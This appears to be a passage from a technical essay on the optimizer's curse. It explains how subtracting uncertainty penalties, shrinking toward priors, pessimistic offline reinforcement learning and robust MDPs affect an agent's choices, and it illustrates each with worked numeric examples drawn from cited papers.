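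The penalty works in these examples because the agent has measured a good option well. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, examine how often to expect such luck. They suppose that the agent has measured a randomly chosen set of options very well and each of the others only once. They compare the best available guarantees for a rule that subtracts a penalty and a rule that adds the same amount as a bonus. Subtracting gives the better guarantee with a probability of at least one half when there are two options, and at least 99 percent when there are a hundred. This is because subtracting works if the agent has measured one good option well, while adding works only if it has measured all the worse options well. The penalty hurts in the second case, which does sometimes happen.

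### When every estimate is equally noisy

Now suppose the agent's measurements of all 101 options have noise of standard deviation 1. Subtracting three standard errors lowers every estimate by 3, so the ranking stays the same. The agent picks the good option about 8 percent of the time, with or without this penalty. Xiao and colleagues note that their rules likewise all pick the option with the highest average when the agent has equally many observations of each.

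An agent that trusts its estimates does better here, with a noisy estimate of the good option, than when it had measured that option precisely. Noise can make the agent overestimate the good option too, which has to happen for that option to beat the highest estimate among a hundred others.

The theorem gives the same result. Buckman and colleagues point out that subtracting one large constant from every estimate would achieve nothing, because it lowers the largest overestimate but increases the underestimation of good options by the same amount. Caution can improve the agent's choice only if the agent is more cautious about some options than others, and it has a reason to be when its uncertainty about them differs.

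Caution can still improve how strongly the agent acts. Suppose a bettor compares ten equally good bets, using equally noisy estimates of their edges, and stakes money on the one that looks best. Each bet's true edge equals the standard error of its estimate, which is the case ν = 1 from the previous section. No penalty can improve the bettor's pick, because all the bets are equally good. But the chosen bet's estimated edge averages 2.54 times its true edge, so a full Kelly stake averages 2.54 times the right size.

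| Stake | Growth with a single bet | Growth with the best-looking of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | 0% | −171% |
| Half Kelly | 50% | 84% |
| Best fraction of Kelly | 50% (fraction 0.50) | 95% (fraction 0.37) |

These are shares of the maximum growth, calculated with the same small-edge approximation as before. Choosing among ten bets makes full Kelly much worse, because the bettor now overestimates the edge almost every time. It also makes a reduced stake work better, because a fixed reduction corrects errors more easily when nearly all of them are overestimates than when they are a mix of overestimates and underestimates.

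### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is Bayesian. The agent starts with a *prior*, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to an option's possible values before it sees the data. It then combines each estimate with the prior and ranks the options by the results. If both the prior and the errors are normally distributed,

adjusted estimate = m + (estimate − m) / (1 + σ²/τ²)

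where m is the average value under the prior, τ is the standard deviation of true values under the prior, and σ is the standard error of the estimate. This pulls every estimate towards m, and it pulls noisy estimates further. If all the estimates are equally noisy and have the same prior, the ranking stays the same, as it does with a penalty.

If the prior is right, the agent needs no further correction for having picked the highest of many estimates. *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid's* (Senn, 2008) explains why. Senn simulated groups of ten drugs, with a noise variance four times the variance of their true effects, so that the formula keeps one fifth of each estimate. In half of the runs he looked at a randomly chosen drug, and in the other half at the drug with the highest estimate. A one-point higher estimate went with a true effect that was 0.19 points higher for the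 random drugs and 0.20 points higher for the winners. The winners had higher estimates, but a given estimate predicted about the same true effect in both groups. The prior already describes the whole population of drugs, so an agent that uses it has in effect compared each drug with all of them.

Shrinking estimates toward a prior helps most when some estimates are much noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated a donor choosing between speculative and well-studied charitable programmes. Both kinds had the same distribution of true effects, but the errors in the estimates for speculative programmes were four times as large. A donor who took the highest estimate chose a speculative programme 93 percent of the time, usually wrongly, and would have saved nearly twice as many lives by ignoring speculative programmes. In the simulation, the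 donor knew the correct prior, and shrinking the estimates toward it removed the systematic overestimation and improved the average result.

This correction can fail if the prior is too wide or too narrow. In the hundred-option example, suppose the prior has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which is too wide. The formula then halves the noisy estimates, and a worthless option still wins whenever any worthless option's original estimate exceeds 2, which happens 90 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula keeps only a fifth of each noisy estimate, and the agent almost always chooses correctly. But that prior would be too narrow if one of the hundred options were really worth 4. Its estimate would typically shrink to about 0.8, and the agent would usually pass it over for the option worth 1.

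The prior must also describe how the options are related. In another of Senn's examples, the best of a group of drugs has an estimate of 3, the others average 1, and the noise variance is half the prior variance. If the drugs' true effects are independent, the adjusted estimate for the best drug is 2. If the group contains 100 closely related drugs that all share one true effect, the adjusted estimate is about 1. The data are the same in both cases and are often not enough to determine which assumption is right.

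An agent that has faced many similar decisions can estimate the prior from them. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) suggests using large collections of similar studies, and *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) lets the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments. This is harder for a decision with few precedents. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* argues that Bayesian remedies are often unrealistic, and that expressing all uncertainty as precise probabilities is a mistake. But an agent that doesn't shrink its estimates acts as though the prior were infinitely wide, which is also an assumption.

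In practice, people often use rougher adjustments. According to titotal, the charity evaluator GiveWell does not explicitly correct for the optimizer's curse, but it multiplies its estimate for deworming programmes by 0.13 because the evidence may not replicate.

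## What does pessimism gain an agent that learns from a fixed dataset?

The agents in the last section chose once from a list of options. In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent has to find a good policy from a fixed dataset, such as a hospital's records, without running new trials. Each possible policy is an option, so the list can be very long. A hospital that chooses between two treatments in each of 20 situations has more than a million possible policies.

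When an agent that can experiment overestimates an action, it tries the action, gets a poor result and lowers its estimate. Its underestimates last longer because it avoids the actions it underestimates. Methods for such agents therefore often add a bonus to the value of rarely tried actions. An offline agent can't test its estimates, so its overestimates remain until someone deploys its policy. They are likely to be largest for the actions with the fewest records.

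Errors also spread from later steps to earlier ones. Many methods plan backwards from the last step, so the value of an action includes the estimated value of the best action at the next step. If that estimate is too high, the value of every action that leads there will be too high as well.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) separates two sources of an offline agent's regret: intrinsic uncertainty, which is error about the states and actions that the best policy would lead to, and spurious correlation, which is error along the path of the policy that the agent picked. Spurious correlation is the optimizer's curse in a problem with many steps, so these errors tend to be overestimates.

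### Subtracting a penalty at every step

Their method, *pessimistic value iteration*, adds a penalty to a standard planning procedure. It assumes a task with a fixed number of steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step:

1. Begin after the last step, where every state has a value of zero because there is nothing left to earn.
2. Go back one step. For each state and action, use the data to estimate the immediate reward plus the value of the state that comes next.
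3. Subtract a penalty, which is larger where the data are thinner.
4. Replace a negative result with zero, and cap the result at the number of steps remaining.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest result and make that result the value of the state. Then repeat from instruction 2 until the first step is done.

The penalties must be large enough that, with high probability, no estimate is wrong by more than its penalty. Subtracting the penalty from each estimate then gives a *lower confidence bound*, a figure that the true value is unlikely to fall below. When there are few enough states to count the records for each one, the penalty is roughly a constant divided by the square root of that count, so quadrupling the records halves the penalty.

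Suppose a doctor chooses between the usual drug and a new one, then later decides whether to continue or switch. The only reward is the patient's degree of recovery at the end, from 0 to 1. The penalty is 1 divided by the square root of the number of records.

| Step | Action | Records | Value at face value | Penalty | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, after the usual drug | Continue | 400 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
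| 2, after the usual drug | Switch | 4 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2, after the new drug | Continue | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2, after the new drug | Switch | 25 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 | Usual drug | 404 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 1 | New drug | 26 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

An agent that takes the records at face value starts and continues the new drug, because the only patient who did so recovered fully. The pessimistic agent values that plan at zero, so it starts and continues the usual drug, which worked fairly well for 400 patients. Its penalties add up with each step, so it values this plan at 0.60, although the average recovery was 0.70. In a task with many steps, its estimate can fall far below the true value.

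Jin and colleagues prove that, if the penalties are large enough, the agent's regret is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. The penalties turn overestimates into underestimates, so errors on the agent's own path no longer add to its regret. The agent can still lose by undervaluing the best policy. It can do this by up to two penalties at each step, because its estimate may already be one penalty too low before it subtracts another. If continuing with the usual drug is really the best plan, the regret in the example is at most 2 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.2. This limit doesn't depend on the number of records about the new drug.

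A pessimistic agent can also do better than the people who produced its data. Suppose the doctors usually gave a poor treatment, but gave a better one often enough to show that it works. An agent that copies them will mostly give the poor treatment, while the pessimistic agent will choose the better one.

Jin and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any method, some environment and dataset make its regret match their upper bound, apart from the constant in the penalty. That constant grows with the number of steps and the complexity of the environment, so the two bounds can still be far apart.

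### Covering one good policy instead of all of them

*Coverage* is how well a dataset samples the states and actions that a policy would produce. Jiang and Xie measure it with a coefficient, C. For each state-action pair, they divide how often the policy would produce it by how often it appears in the dataset, and C is the largest of these ratios. If a policy would give a certain drug to a certain kind of patient in 10 percent of its decisions, and only 1 percent of the records show this, C is at least 10. If no record shows it, C is infinite.

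In their guarantees, an agent's regret relative to a given policy shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where n is the number of records. For an ordinary method, C is the largest coefficient of any policy the agent might choose, but for a pessimistic method it is the coefficient of the given policy alone. The main gain from pessimism is therefore that the data need to cover only one good policy instead of every policy.

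The difference can be huge. Suppose a task has 30 steps with two actions at each, and every sequence of actions leads somewhere different. There are more than a billion sequences, so whatever the dataset contains, at least one policy has a C of more than a billion. But if the data come from a good policy, C for that policy is 1.

Jiang and Xie illustrate the gain with three options. In a version of their example with numbers added, the agent has these estimates:

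| Option | True value | Estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7.5 | 6 to 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 1 to 15 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 6.5 to 7.5 |

An agent that trusts its estimates takes option 2 and loses 6. A pessimistic agent takes option 3, which has the highest lower bound, and loses only 1 relative to option 1, the best option. The true value of the option it takes is at least that option's lower bound, which is at least option 1's lower bound. The agent can therefore lose at most the gap between option 1's true value and its lower bound, which is 8 − 6 = 2, however wide option 2's range is.

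The same argument works for options other than the best one. If the agent has measured the best option badly and a slightly worse one well, it can still count on doing nearly as well as the slightly worse one.

If the dataset covers only mediocre policies, however, the guarantee ensures only mediocre results. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, advises against deploying a learned policy when coverage is poor. Steier also notes that existing guarantees assume the agent's class of models or value functions includes the true one, and says offline learning is poorly understood when this assumption fails. Such misspecification can cause errors that persist however much data the agent has, and a penalty for sparse data does not protect against them.

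In most tasks an agent can't calculate C, because it depends on how the environment would respond to a policy that nobody has tried. Jiang and Xie describe an agent that instead keeps, for each policy, all the value functions that fit the data about as well as the best-fitting one. It then values the policy at the lowest estimate any of them gives, which is a form of robust planning. When a dataset covers a policy poorly, very different value functions can fit, so the lowest estimate tends to be low. The agent gets the benefit of single-policy coverage without knowing C.

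### How much pessimism, and about what

Buckman and colleagues extend their bound on the regret of choosing among options to policies, and add a pessimism level α. At α = 0 the agent takes the data at face value, and at α = 1 it subtracts the full penalty. Let u(π) be a margin of error for the estimated value of policy π that holds with high probability. Their Theorem 3 states that, with high probability,

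regret ≤ min over π of { [value of the best policy − value of π] + (1 + α) u(π) } + (1 − α) max over π of u(π)

The term with 1 + α is the loss due to caution. It grows as α rises but is small if the agent has measured at least one good policy well. The term with 1 − α comes from the worst-measured policy and disappears at α = 1. Setting α to 0 gives the paper's Theorem 2, the bound for ordinary methods.

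The table compares two cases. In one, the agent has measured the best policy with a margin of 1 and another policy with a margin of 20. In the other, every policy has a margin of 5.

| Pessimism level α | Limit on regret, best policy well measured | Limit on regret, all policies equally uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 |

Pessimism gains nothing in the last column, just as subtracting the same penalty from every option gained nothing in the last section.

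Buckman and colleagues write that the best α generally lies between 0 and 1. This doesn't follow from the bound. The bound never rises as α increases, because no policy has a margin larger than the largest one. If full pessimism does worse in practice than moderate pessimism, the difference must come from the actual regret, which can be well below the bound.

They also compare two kinds of penalty. An *uncertainty penalty*, like the one in pessimistic value iteration, depends on how much data the agent has. A *proximal penalty* depends on how far the agent's policy departs from the behaviour in the dataset. Suppose a hospital has given an old treatment 9,000 times and a new one 1,000 times, and the new one clearly works better. The uncertainty penalty from the drug example is about 0.01 for the old treatment and 0.03 for the new one, so the agent switches to the new treatment. A proximal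 penalty pulls the agent towards the old treatment, and would still do so with a hundred times as many records of each.

Both penalties can make the agent commit less to its estimates. An uncertainty penalty does this where data are scarce, while a proximal penalty does it wherever following the estimates would mean departing from past behaviour, which is the default here. Buckman and colleagues show that a proximal penalty is an uncertainty penalty that ignores the data and assumes the largest possible uncertainty everywhere. An agent with a proximal penalty may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

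An agent that copies its dataset also gets worse if somebody adds many random actions to a small set of expert demonstrations. An agent with an uncertainty penalty should perform about as well as before, because it still has the expert data.

### Tests in a gridworld and in simple video games

Buckman and colleagues tested these predictions in a gridworld, where an agent moves around an 8-by-8 board. The rewards were random, and one move in five went in a random direction. They compared four agents: one that copied the dataset, one that took it at face value, and two pessimistic ones, one with an uncertainty penalty and the other with a proximal penalty. In one experiment, they gave each agent 2,000 recorded moves and varied the policy that collected them from random to optimal. In another, they used a half-random policy to collect the data and varied the size of the dataset from 1 move to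 200,000. They averaged the results over 1,000 trials.

The results broadly matched the predictions. The agent that took the data at face value did well when the recorded policy was random enough to try everything. It did worst when the data came from a near-optimal policy, because such a policy rarely makes mistakes and so leaves little record of their consequences. The copying agent showed the opposite pattern. The agent with an uncertainty penalty did best overall. The agent with a proximal penalty did somewhat better than the copying agent, but didn't approach the optimum as the dataset grew.

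The gridworld experiments used a pessimism level found by trying several values and seeing which worked. An offline agent can't do this, because it would have to test its policies in the real environment. The results therefore show what pessimism can achieve at a suitable level, but not how an offline agent could find that level.

The second set of tests used four games from MinAtar, a collection of simplified Atari games, with 500,000 recorded moves per dataset. The agents were neural networks, and Buckman and colleagues knew of no sound way to calculate their uncertainty, so they tested only the proximal penalty. In most of the games, the pessimistic agent combined the strengths of the other two approaches. It matched a near-optimal policy when the data came from one, and improved somewhat on the recorded policy when the data were more varied.

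Freeway was the exception, and there undercommitting did more harm than committing fully. The pessimistic agent barely improved on copying the recorded policy, while the agent that took the data at face value played almost perfectly when that policy was moderately random. Those datasets evidently contained enough information to find a very good policy, but the penalty kept the pessimistic agent from using it. One would expect this from a proximal penalty, because it doesn't fade when the data are good.

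The game results are weaker evidence than the gridworld results because they average only three trials, and Buckman and colleagues report that performance varied widely during training and often collapsed after a good start. But the researchers also cite supporting evidence from full Atari games, where methods that take the data at face value did well with very large and varied datasets but failed with smaller or less varied ones.

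The same problem may affect agents that can experiment. Many store their experience and train on it repeatedly between trials, so for a while they learn from a fixed dataset. These agents often get worse when they train too much on each new piece of experience. Buckman and colleagues suggest this happens because the extra training brings them closer to what an ordinary offline method would learn.

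### From the theory to neural networks

Three methods from 2020 brought pessimism into wide use with neural networks. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated values of actions that are rare in the dataset. MOPO and MOReL learn a world model and plan in a pessimistic version of it. Buckman and colleagues class conservative Q-learning as proximal and the other two as uncertainty-aware. MOPO and MOReL estimate uncertainty with an ensemble of models. Models trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong, and Buckman and colleagues consider this way of estimating uncertainty poorly justified in theory.

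A gap between theory and practice remained in 2025. Jiang and Xie explain that pessimistic value iteration needs a margin of error for every state and action, which is hard to get outside simple linear models. Practitioners often calculate the margin from the last layer of a neural network instead, but this breaks the theoretical guarantee.

Another common method penalises the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability of choosing an action and that action's probability in the dataset. The logarithm grows so slowly that the ratio can become enormous while the penalty stays small. Jiang and Xie cite recent work on training language models from human feedback, which found that such a penalty alone doesn't keep a model close to its data.

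### The case against pessimism

Xiao and colleagues dispute the view that theory favours pessimism. They study a single choice among k options, where the agent has observed option i a total of nᵢ times. Each rule they consider picks the option with the highest value of

average reward + b/√nᵢ

A negative b gives a pessimistic rule and a positive b an optimistic one. With b = 0, the agent uses the averages without adjustment. They prove that, for any b within a certain range on either side of zero, the worst-case regret is at most a constant times √(log(kn)/n_min), where n is the total number of observations and n_min is the number for the least-tried option. They also prove that no rule can guarantee regret below a constant times 1/√n_min. All these rules are therefore *minimax optimal* up to a logarithmic factor, which means that their worst-case regret is about as low as any rule can guarantee.

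Suppose an agent has tried one option thousands of times and another only once. A pessimistic agent will probably miss the rarely tried option if it is excellent, and an optimistic agent will probably take it if it is terrible. The loss can be equally large either way, so neither pessimism nor optimism has the better worst case.

However, this standard is of very little use when coverage is uneven. If there is even one option that the agent has tried only once, the limit on regret is larger than the largest possible loss, whatever the rule. Pessimism should help most with such datasets, but the benefit can't be seen by comparing worst cases.

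Xiao and colleagues therefore also ask whether any rule does nearly as well as possible on every individual problem, and prove that none does. Their proof uses two options and a pair of mirrored problems, with a different option better in each. A rule that leans towards one option does extremely well in the problem where that option is better. As the data grow, any rule's regret in at least one such problem becomes arbitrarily many times larger than the regret of the rule that leans towards the better option.

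These are ratios between very small numbers. In the two problems used in the proof, with 100 observations of each option, an agent that takes the higher average chooses wrongly less than once in a trillion tries. The result shows that no rule is best everywhere, but not that the choice of rule makes a practical difference in these problems.

### What still favours pessimism

Xiao and colleagues also propose a weighted criterion under which pessimism does perform better. They divide the regret on each problem by how hard it would be to estimate the best option's value if one already knew which option was best. The pessimistic rule's worst-case ratio is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, while the ratios for the optimistic rule and the rule that uses unadjusted averages can grow without limit.

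This result depends heavily on the weighting, which discounts a large regret when the agent has measured the best option badly. That is also when a pessimistic agent does worst. Xiao and colleagues accept this, and present the result as showing that pessimism helps when the data contain enough information about the best option's value. They read the lower bound of Jin and colleagues in a similar way, since it also measures regret relative to the uncertainty about the best policy. The two papers therefore disagree more about how to score an agent than about the mathematics.

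Jiang and Xie add that the pessimistic rule maximises the worst-case value of the agent's choice, a different goal from minimising its worst-case regret. They recommend judging a method by the measure it is meant to optimise. But someone who cares about regret still has reason to ask how well a pessimistic agent limits it.

A less abstract argument for pessimism is the result from the last section that, when a random set of options is well measured and the rest are not, the pessimistic rule usually has a better regret bound than the optimistic one. The only exception is when the m well-measured options happen to be exactly the m worst of the k. The chance that the pessimistic rule has the better bound is therefore

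1 − m!(k − m)!/k!

which is always at least 1 − 1/k. With ten options, five of them well measured, it is 99.6 percent.

This result compares upper limits on regret, so Xiao and colleagues also simulated the regret itself. With two options, the pessimistic and optimistic rules each did best in half of the problems. The researchers then generated up to 10,000 random problems for each number of options. The share of problems in which the pessimistic rule did best quickly approached 100 percent as the number of options grew.

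Real datasets don't sample options at random, which can help or hurt a pessimistic agent. In another simulation with 100 options, Xiao and colleagues put 30 percent of the observations on either the best option or the tenth best, as a competent decision-maker might. The pessimistic rule did best in both cases. The optimistic rule did best when the data hardly included the best option, or any of the ten best. A hospital's records could look like that if a much better treatment had just arrived. A pessimistic agent would keep recommending the old treatments, and without new trials it would never learn from its records that the new one was better.

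## What does planning for the worst plausible model gain?

A pessimistic agent can keep a single world model and lower its estimates where the data are thin, or it can keep a set of models and choose the policy whose worst result across the set is best. Such a set is called an *uncertainty set*, and an MDP with one is a *robust MDP*. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, begin by observing that the best policy for an MDP can be very sensitive to its transition probabilities, which people often estimate poorly. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, worked on the same idea at about the same time.

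Let R(π, P) be the expected total reward of policy π when the transition probabilities are P, and let 𝒫 be the uncertainty set. The robust agent solves

max over π of { min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) }

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) have the same worry about estimated probabilities. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* they use past observations to build a set of models that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. If the true model is in the set, the agent's policy can't do worse than it would under the worst model there, so this guarantee holds with at least the chosen probability.

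### One risky decision

Suppose a risky action gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 20 if it fails, while a safe action always gains 5. If the risky action succeeds with probability *p*, its expected value is 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20. The agent estimates that *p* is 0.9, so the expected value is 7. An agent that acts on this estimate takes the risky action, but a robust agent uses the lowest plausible *p* instead.

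| Lowest plausible success probability | Worst-case value of the risky action | Robust agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | Safe |
| 0.80 | 4 | Safe |
| 0.833 | 5 | Either |
| 0.85 | 5.5 | Risky |
| 0.90 | 7 | Risky |

Whether the agent takes the risk depends on the size of the set of plausible models. After 18 successes in 20 trials, the success probability is at least 0.72 with 95 percent confidence, so the agent chooses the safe option. After 90 successes in 100 trials, this lower bound rises to about 0.84, and the agent takes the risk.

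Playing safe has a regret of 2 if *p* really is 0.9, while taking the risk has a regret of 4 if *p* is 0.7. Which choice has the higher average regret depends on how likely each case is, and the robust agent doesn't consider this. If its estimate of 0.9 is right on average, taking the risk has the higher average reward, however wide the set is. Robust planning therefore assumes that errors will go against the agent, but provides no evidence that they do.

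The agent's choice also depends on its aim of maximizing the worst-case value. Suppose *p* could be anything from 0.7 to 1. The largest possible regret is 4 for the risky action, when *p* is 0.7, and 5 for the safe action, when *p* is 1. An agent minimizing its largest possible regret would therefore choose the risky action.

### The robust Bellman equation

In a task with many steps, the agent can work backwards from the end, much as in pessimistic value iteration. Let 𝒫(s, a) be the set of plausible distributions over the next state after action *a* in state *s*, and let V_t(s) be the value of being in state *s* at step *t*. The *robust Bellman equation* is

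V_t(s) = max over a of { min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + V_{t+1}(s′) ] }

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and r(s, a, s′) is the immediate reward. For each action, the agent finds the plausible distribution that gives the lowest value. It then picks the action for which this value is highest.

The equation relies on *rectangularity*, the assumption that an imagined adversary can choose the worst distribution for each state and action independently of its other choices. Grand-Clément (2026), in lecture notes also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains why this makes the problem tractable. Once the agent has fixed its policy, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which the "actions" are transition probabilities and the aim is to lower the agent's reward. The usual methods for MDPs can therefore find the worst case.

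Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case value of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, and NP-hard problems are widely regarded as intractable. Wiesemann and colleagues showed the same for finding the best robust policy. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) gives cases where, even with only two possible models, it is NP-hard to find the best policy among those that ignore the past and don't randomise. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) proves that rectangular sets are in general the only ones that allow this kind of step-by-step planning.

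The extra computation is modest with a rectangular set. In Iyengar's tests, robust value iteration took slightly less than twice as long as ordinary value iteration with 500 states and nearly five times as long with 2,000, although Iyengar hadn't optimised the code.

Grand-Clément's notes also prove that, if the set is rectangular, closed and convex, the robust policy is an ordinary optimal policy for one model in the set. A robust agent therefore still optimizes fully, but for a more pessimistic model than its best estimate.

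### Worst cases that can't happen together

A rectangular adversary can choose the worst case at every step. Suppose a plan has ten steps that must all succeed, and each step's success probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1, independently of the others. The plan succeeds 60 percent of the time on average. The robust agent estimates 35 percent because it plans for the case in which all ten probabilities are 0.9, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring.

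The assumed combination can even be impossible. Iyengar describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are either blue or green. Somebody draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. Suppose there are between 15 and 45 blue balls, and a bet pays $1 if the ball is red. The bet is worth 33 cents however many balls are blue, because 30 of the 90 balls are red.

A robust agent with a rectangular set values the bet at 20 cents. For the first announcement, the worst case is 15 blue balls, which leaves a 50 percent chance that the ball isn't green. For the second, the worst case is 45 blue balls, because then only 40 percent of the balls that aren't green are red. Multiplying the two gives a 20 percent chance of red, which no possible urn would produce. If somebody offered 25 cents for the bet, the agent would sell it and lose 8 cents on average, even though the agent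 knew the chance of red exactly.

Iyengar still considers rectangularity reasonable when the sources of doubt at different steps are independent, or when conditions can change between visits to the same state. A driver who returns to a junction much later may find different traffic. But in a fast data network, delays may hardly change between visits, so an adversary who can reset them each time is unrealistic.

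### Less conservative sets

One remedy is to restrict the adversary. A milder form of rectangularity, called *s-rectangularity*, lets it choose separately for each state but not for each action in that state. An example adapted from Grand-Clément shows how much this can matter. An agent presses one of two buttons ten times. One button gives a reward of 1 and the other gives none, but the agent doesn't know which.

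If the adversary chooses separately for each button, it can make both fail, so the agent can expect to earn nothing. If exactly one button must work but the adversary can switch them between presses, the agent can guarantee an average of 5 by tossing a coin before each press. If the same button works throughout, the agent can toss a coin for the first press, learn from the result which button works, and keep pressing that one, earning an average of 9.5. Learning is useless against the first two adversaries, so an agent that plans against them will undervalue its ability to correct its own mistakes.

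In *Robust Markov Decision Process*, Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018) let a few shared factors determine the transition probabilities in many states. A patient's general health, for example, might affect the chance of recovery at every stage of an illness. The adversary must choose values for these factors, so it can't make each stage as bad as possible independently of the others.

Another remedy is a *percentile criterion*, which values a policy at, say, the 10th percentile of its results across the plausible models. A fixed set that contains the truth with 90 percent probability is often stricter. In the risky decision, a central 90 percent interval for *p* leaves out 5 percent of values at each end, so its worst model is at the 5th percentile. Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, explain that the ideal set leaves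 out only the models in which the policy does worst. Different policies do badly in different models, so the set must change with the policy.

They also object that a percentile criterion evaluates policies under only one bad model, so it can't distinguish two policies that do equally well under that model but very differently under others. If the lowest plausible *p* in the risky decision is 0.833, a robust agent has no reason to prefer either action, even though the risky one is worth 2 more under the best estimate.

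### Weighting the models

*Soft robustness* takes all the plausible models into account but gives more weight to the bad ones. Guo and colleagues do this by drawing N models at random from the agent's beliefs at each step and using the k-th worst. They prove that this is the same as averaging over all the models with weights proportional to

F^(k−1) (1 − F)^(N−k)

where F is the share of models that give a lower value than the one being weighted. With N = k = 1, all models keep their original weight. With k = 1 and a larger N, the weight shifts towards the worst models.

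Suppose the agent in the risky decision thinks *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0.8 to 1. The table shows what happens when it uses the worst of the models it draws.

| Models drawn | Average of the lowest success probability | Value of the risky action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 0.867 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.818 | 4.5 |
| Very many | 0.800 | 4.0 |

The agent takes the risk if it draws fewer than five models and plays safe if it draws more. A robust agent whose set runs from 0.8 to 1 always plays safe, as in the last row.

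On D4RL, a standard collection of offline learning tasks, the method clearly beat the best earlier methods in 9 of 18 cases and was competitive in the rest, using the same settings throughout. This suggests that softer caution can work well. But the tests compared complete methods, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from weighting the models.

An agent can also combine several nested sets, each with its own confidence level, as in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Suppose the agent is 90 percent confident that *p* is at least 0.85 and certain that it is at least 0.7. The lowest possible average of *p* is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.835. This makes the risky action worth 5.05, so the agent narrowly prefers it. If the agent used only the wider set, it would choose the safe action.

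Weighting the models is harder when one unknown model governs every step. Grand-Clément notes that finding the policy with the best average result is then intractable in general, even with two models. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing new models at each step, but a real error in the agent's model would usually persist across steps.

### Penalties are uncertainty sets in another form

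The penalties of offline learning can produce the same choices as a robust planner. Suppose the uncertainty set contains every distribution that the adversary can reach by moving at most a share ε of the probability from some outcomes to others. To do the most harm, the adversary moves it from the best outcome to the worst, which lowers the estimated value by

ε × (value of the best outcome − value of the worst outcome)

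as long as the best outcome has at least that much probability. In the risky decision, lowering *p* from 0.9 to 0.85 moves a share of 0.05 between outcomes that differ by 30. The worst-case value is therefore 1.5 below the estimate, and an agent that subtracted a penalty of 1.5 would make the same choice. If ε shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records, so does the penalty.

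Conversely, subtracting a penalty *b* is the same as planning for the worst distribution among those that lower the estimated value by at most *b*, provided that some distribution lowers it by exactly *b*. Pessimistic value iteration sets a separate penalty for each state and action, so it behaves like a robust planner with a rectangular set. It has the same weakness, because its penalties add up as though every estimate along the path were too high at once. A proximal penalty ignores how much data the agent has, so it corresponds to a set that never shrinks.

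Penalizing uncertainty and planning for the worst plausible model give different results when an agent is unsure about something that doesn't matter. Guo and colleagues point out that an agent may not know which of several states will come next, even though they all lead to much the same future. A penalty based only on uncertainty about the next state still lowers the action's estimated value, while a robust agent's estimate doesn't drop because the best and worst outcomes have the same value.

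### When the world changes after training

So far the agent has been unsure about the environment that produced its data. The environment may also change before the agent uses its policy. A robot trained in a simulator, for example, will meet slightly different physics in the real world, and more data from the simulator wouldn't remove this difference.

The agent in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, 2023) considers every model of the training environment that fits the data. For each model, it also considers every way the environment might have changed by the time of use. It then chooses the policy whose worst result across all these combinations is best.

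In the risky decision, suppose the data are consistent with a success probability as low as 0.87 during training, and that the probability could fall by 0.05 afterwards. Either doubt alone would leave the risky action worth more than 5. Together they lower *p* to 0.82 and the value to 4.6, so the agent chooses the safe action. With enough data the first doubt disappears, the worst case rises to 0.85, and the agent takes the risk.

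Blanchet and colleagues prove that the agent's shortfall against the best robust policy shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of recorded runs. The result requires data covering the situations that the best robust policy would meet in every changed environment the agent considers. This condition is stricter than covering one policy in one environment, but much weaker than covering every policy.

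*Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Shi and Chi, 2024) handles the first doubt with a penalty for thin data and the second with an uncertainty set. The set contains all distributions within a certain *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (a common measure of how much two distributions differ) of the estimate. It excludes any model that gives a positive probability to an outcome the estimate treats as impossible, so enlarging the set won't make the agent plan for a rare disaster that never appeared in the data.

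### What robustness costs and gains in tests

Iyengar compared robust and ordinary policies in randomly generated problems with 100 or 200 states, in which an agent decides at each step whether to stop and collect a reward or accept a penalty to continue. With sets of plausible models built for 95 percent confidence, the robust policy earned about 15 percent less than the ordinary policy if the estimated model was exactly right. In the worst case, it earned more than two and a half times as much. Iyengar suggests that the loss under the estimated model was small because the two policies differed in only a few critical states.

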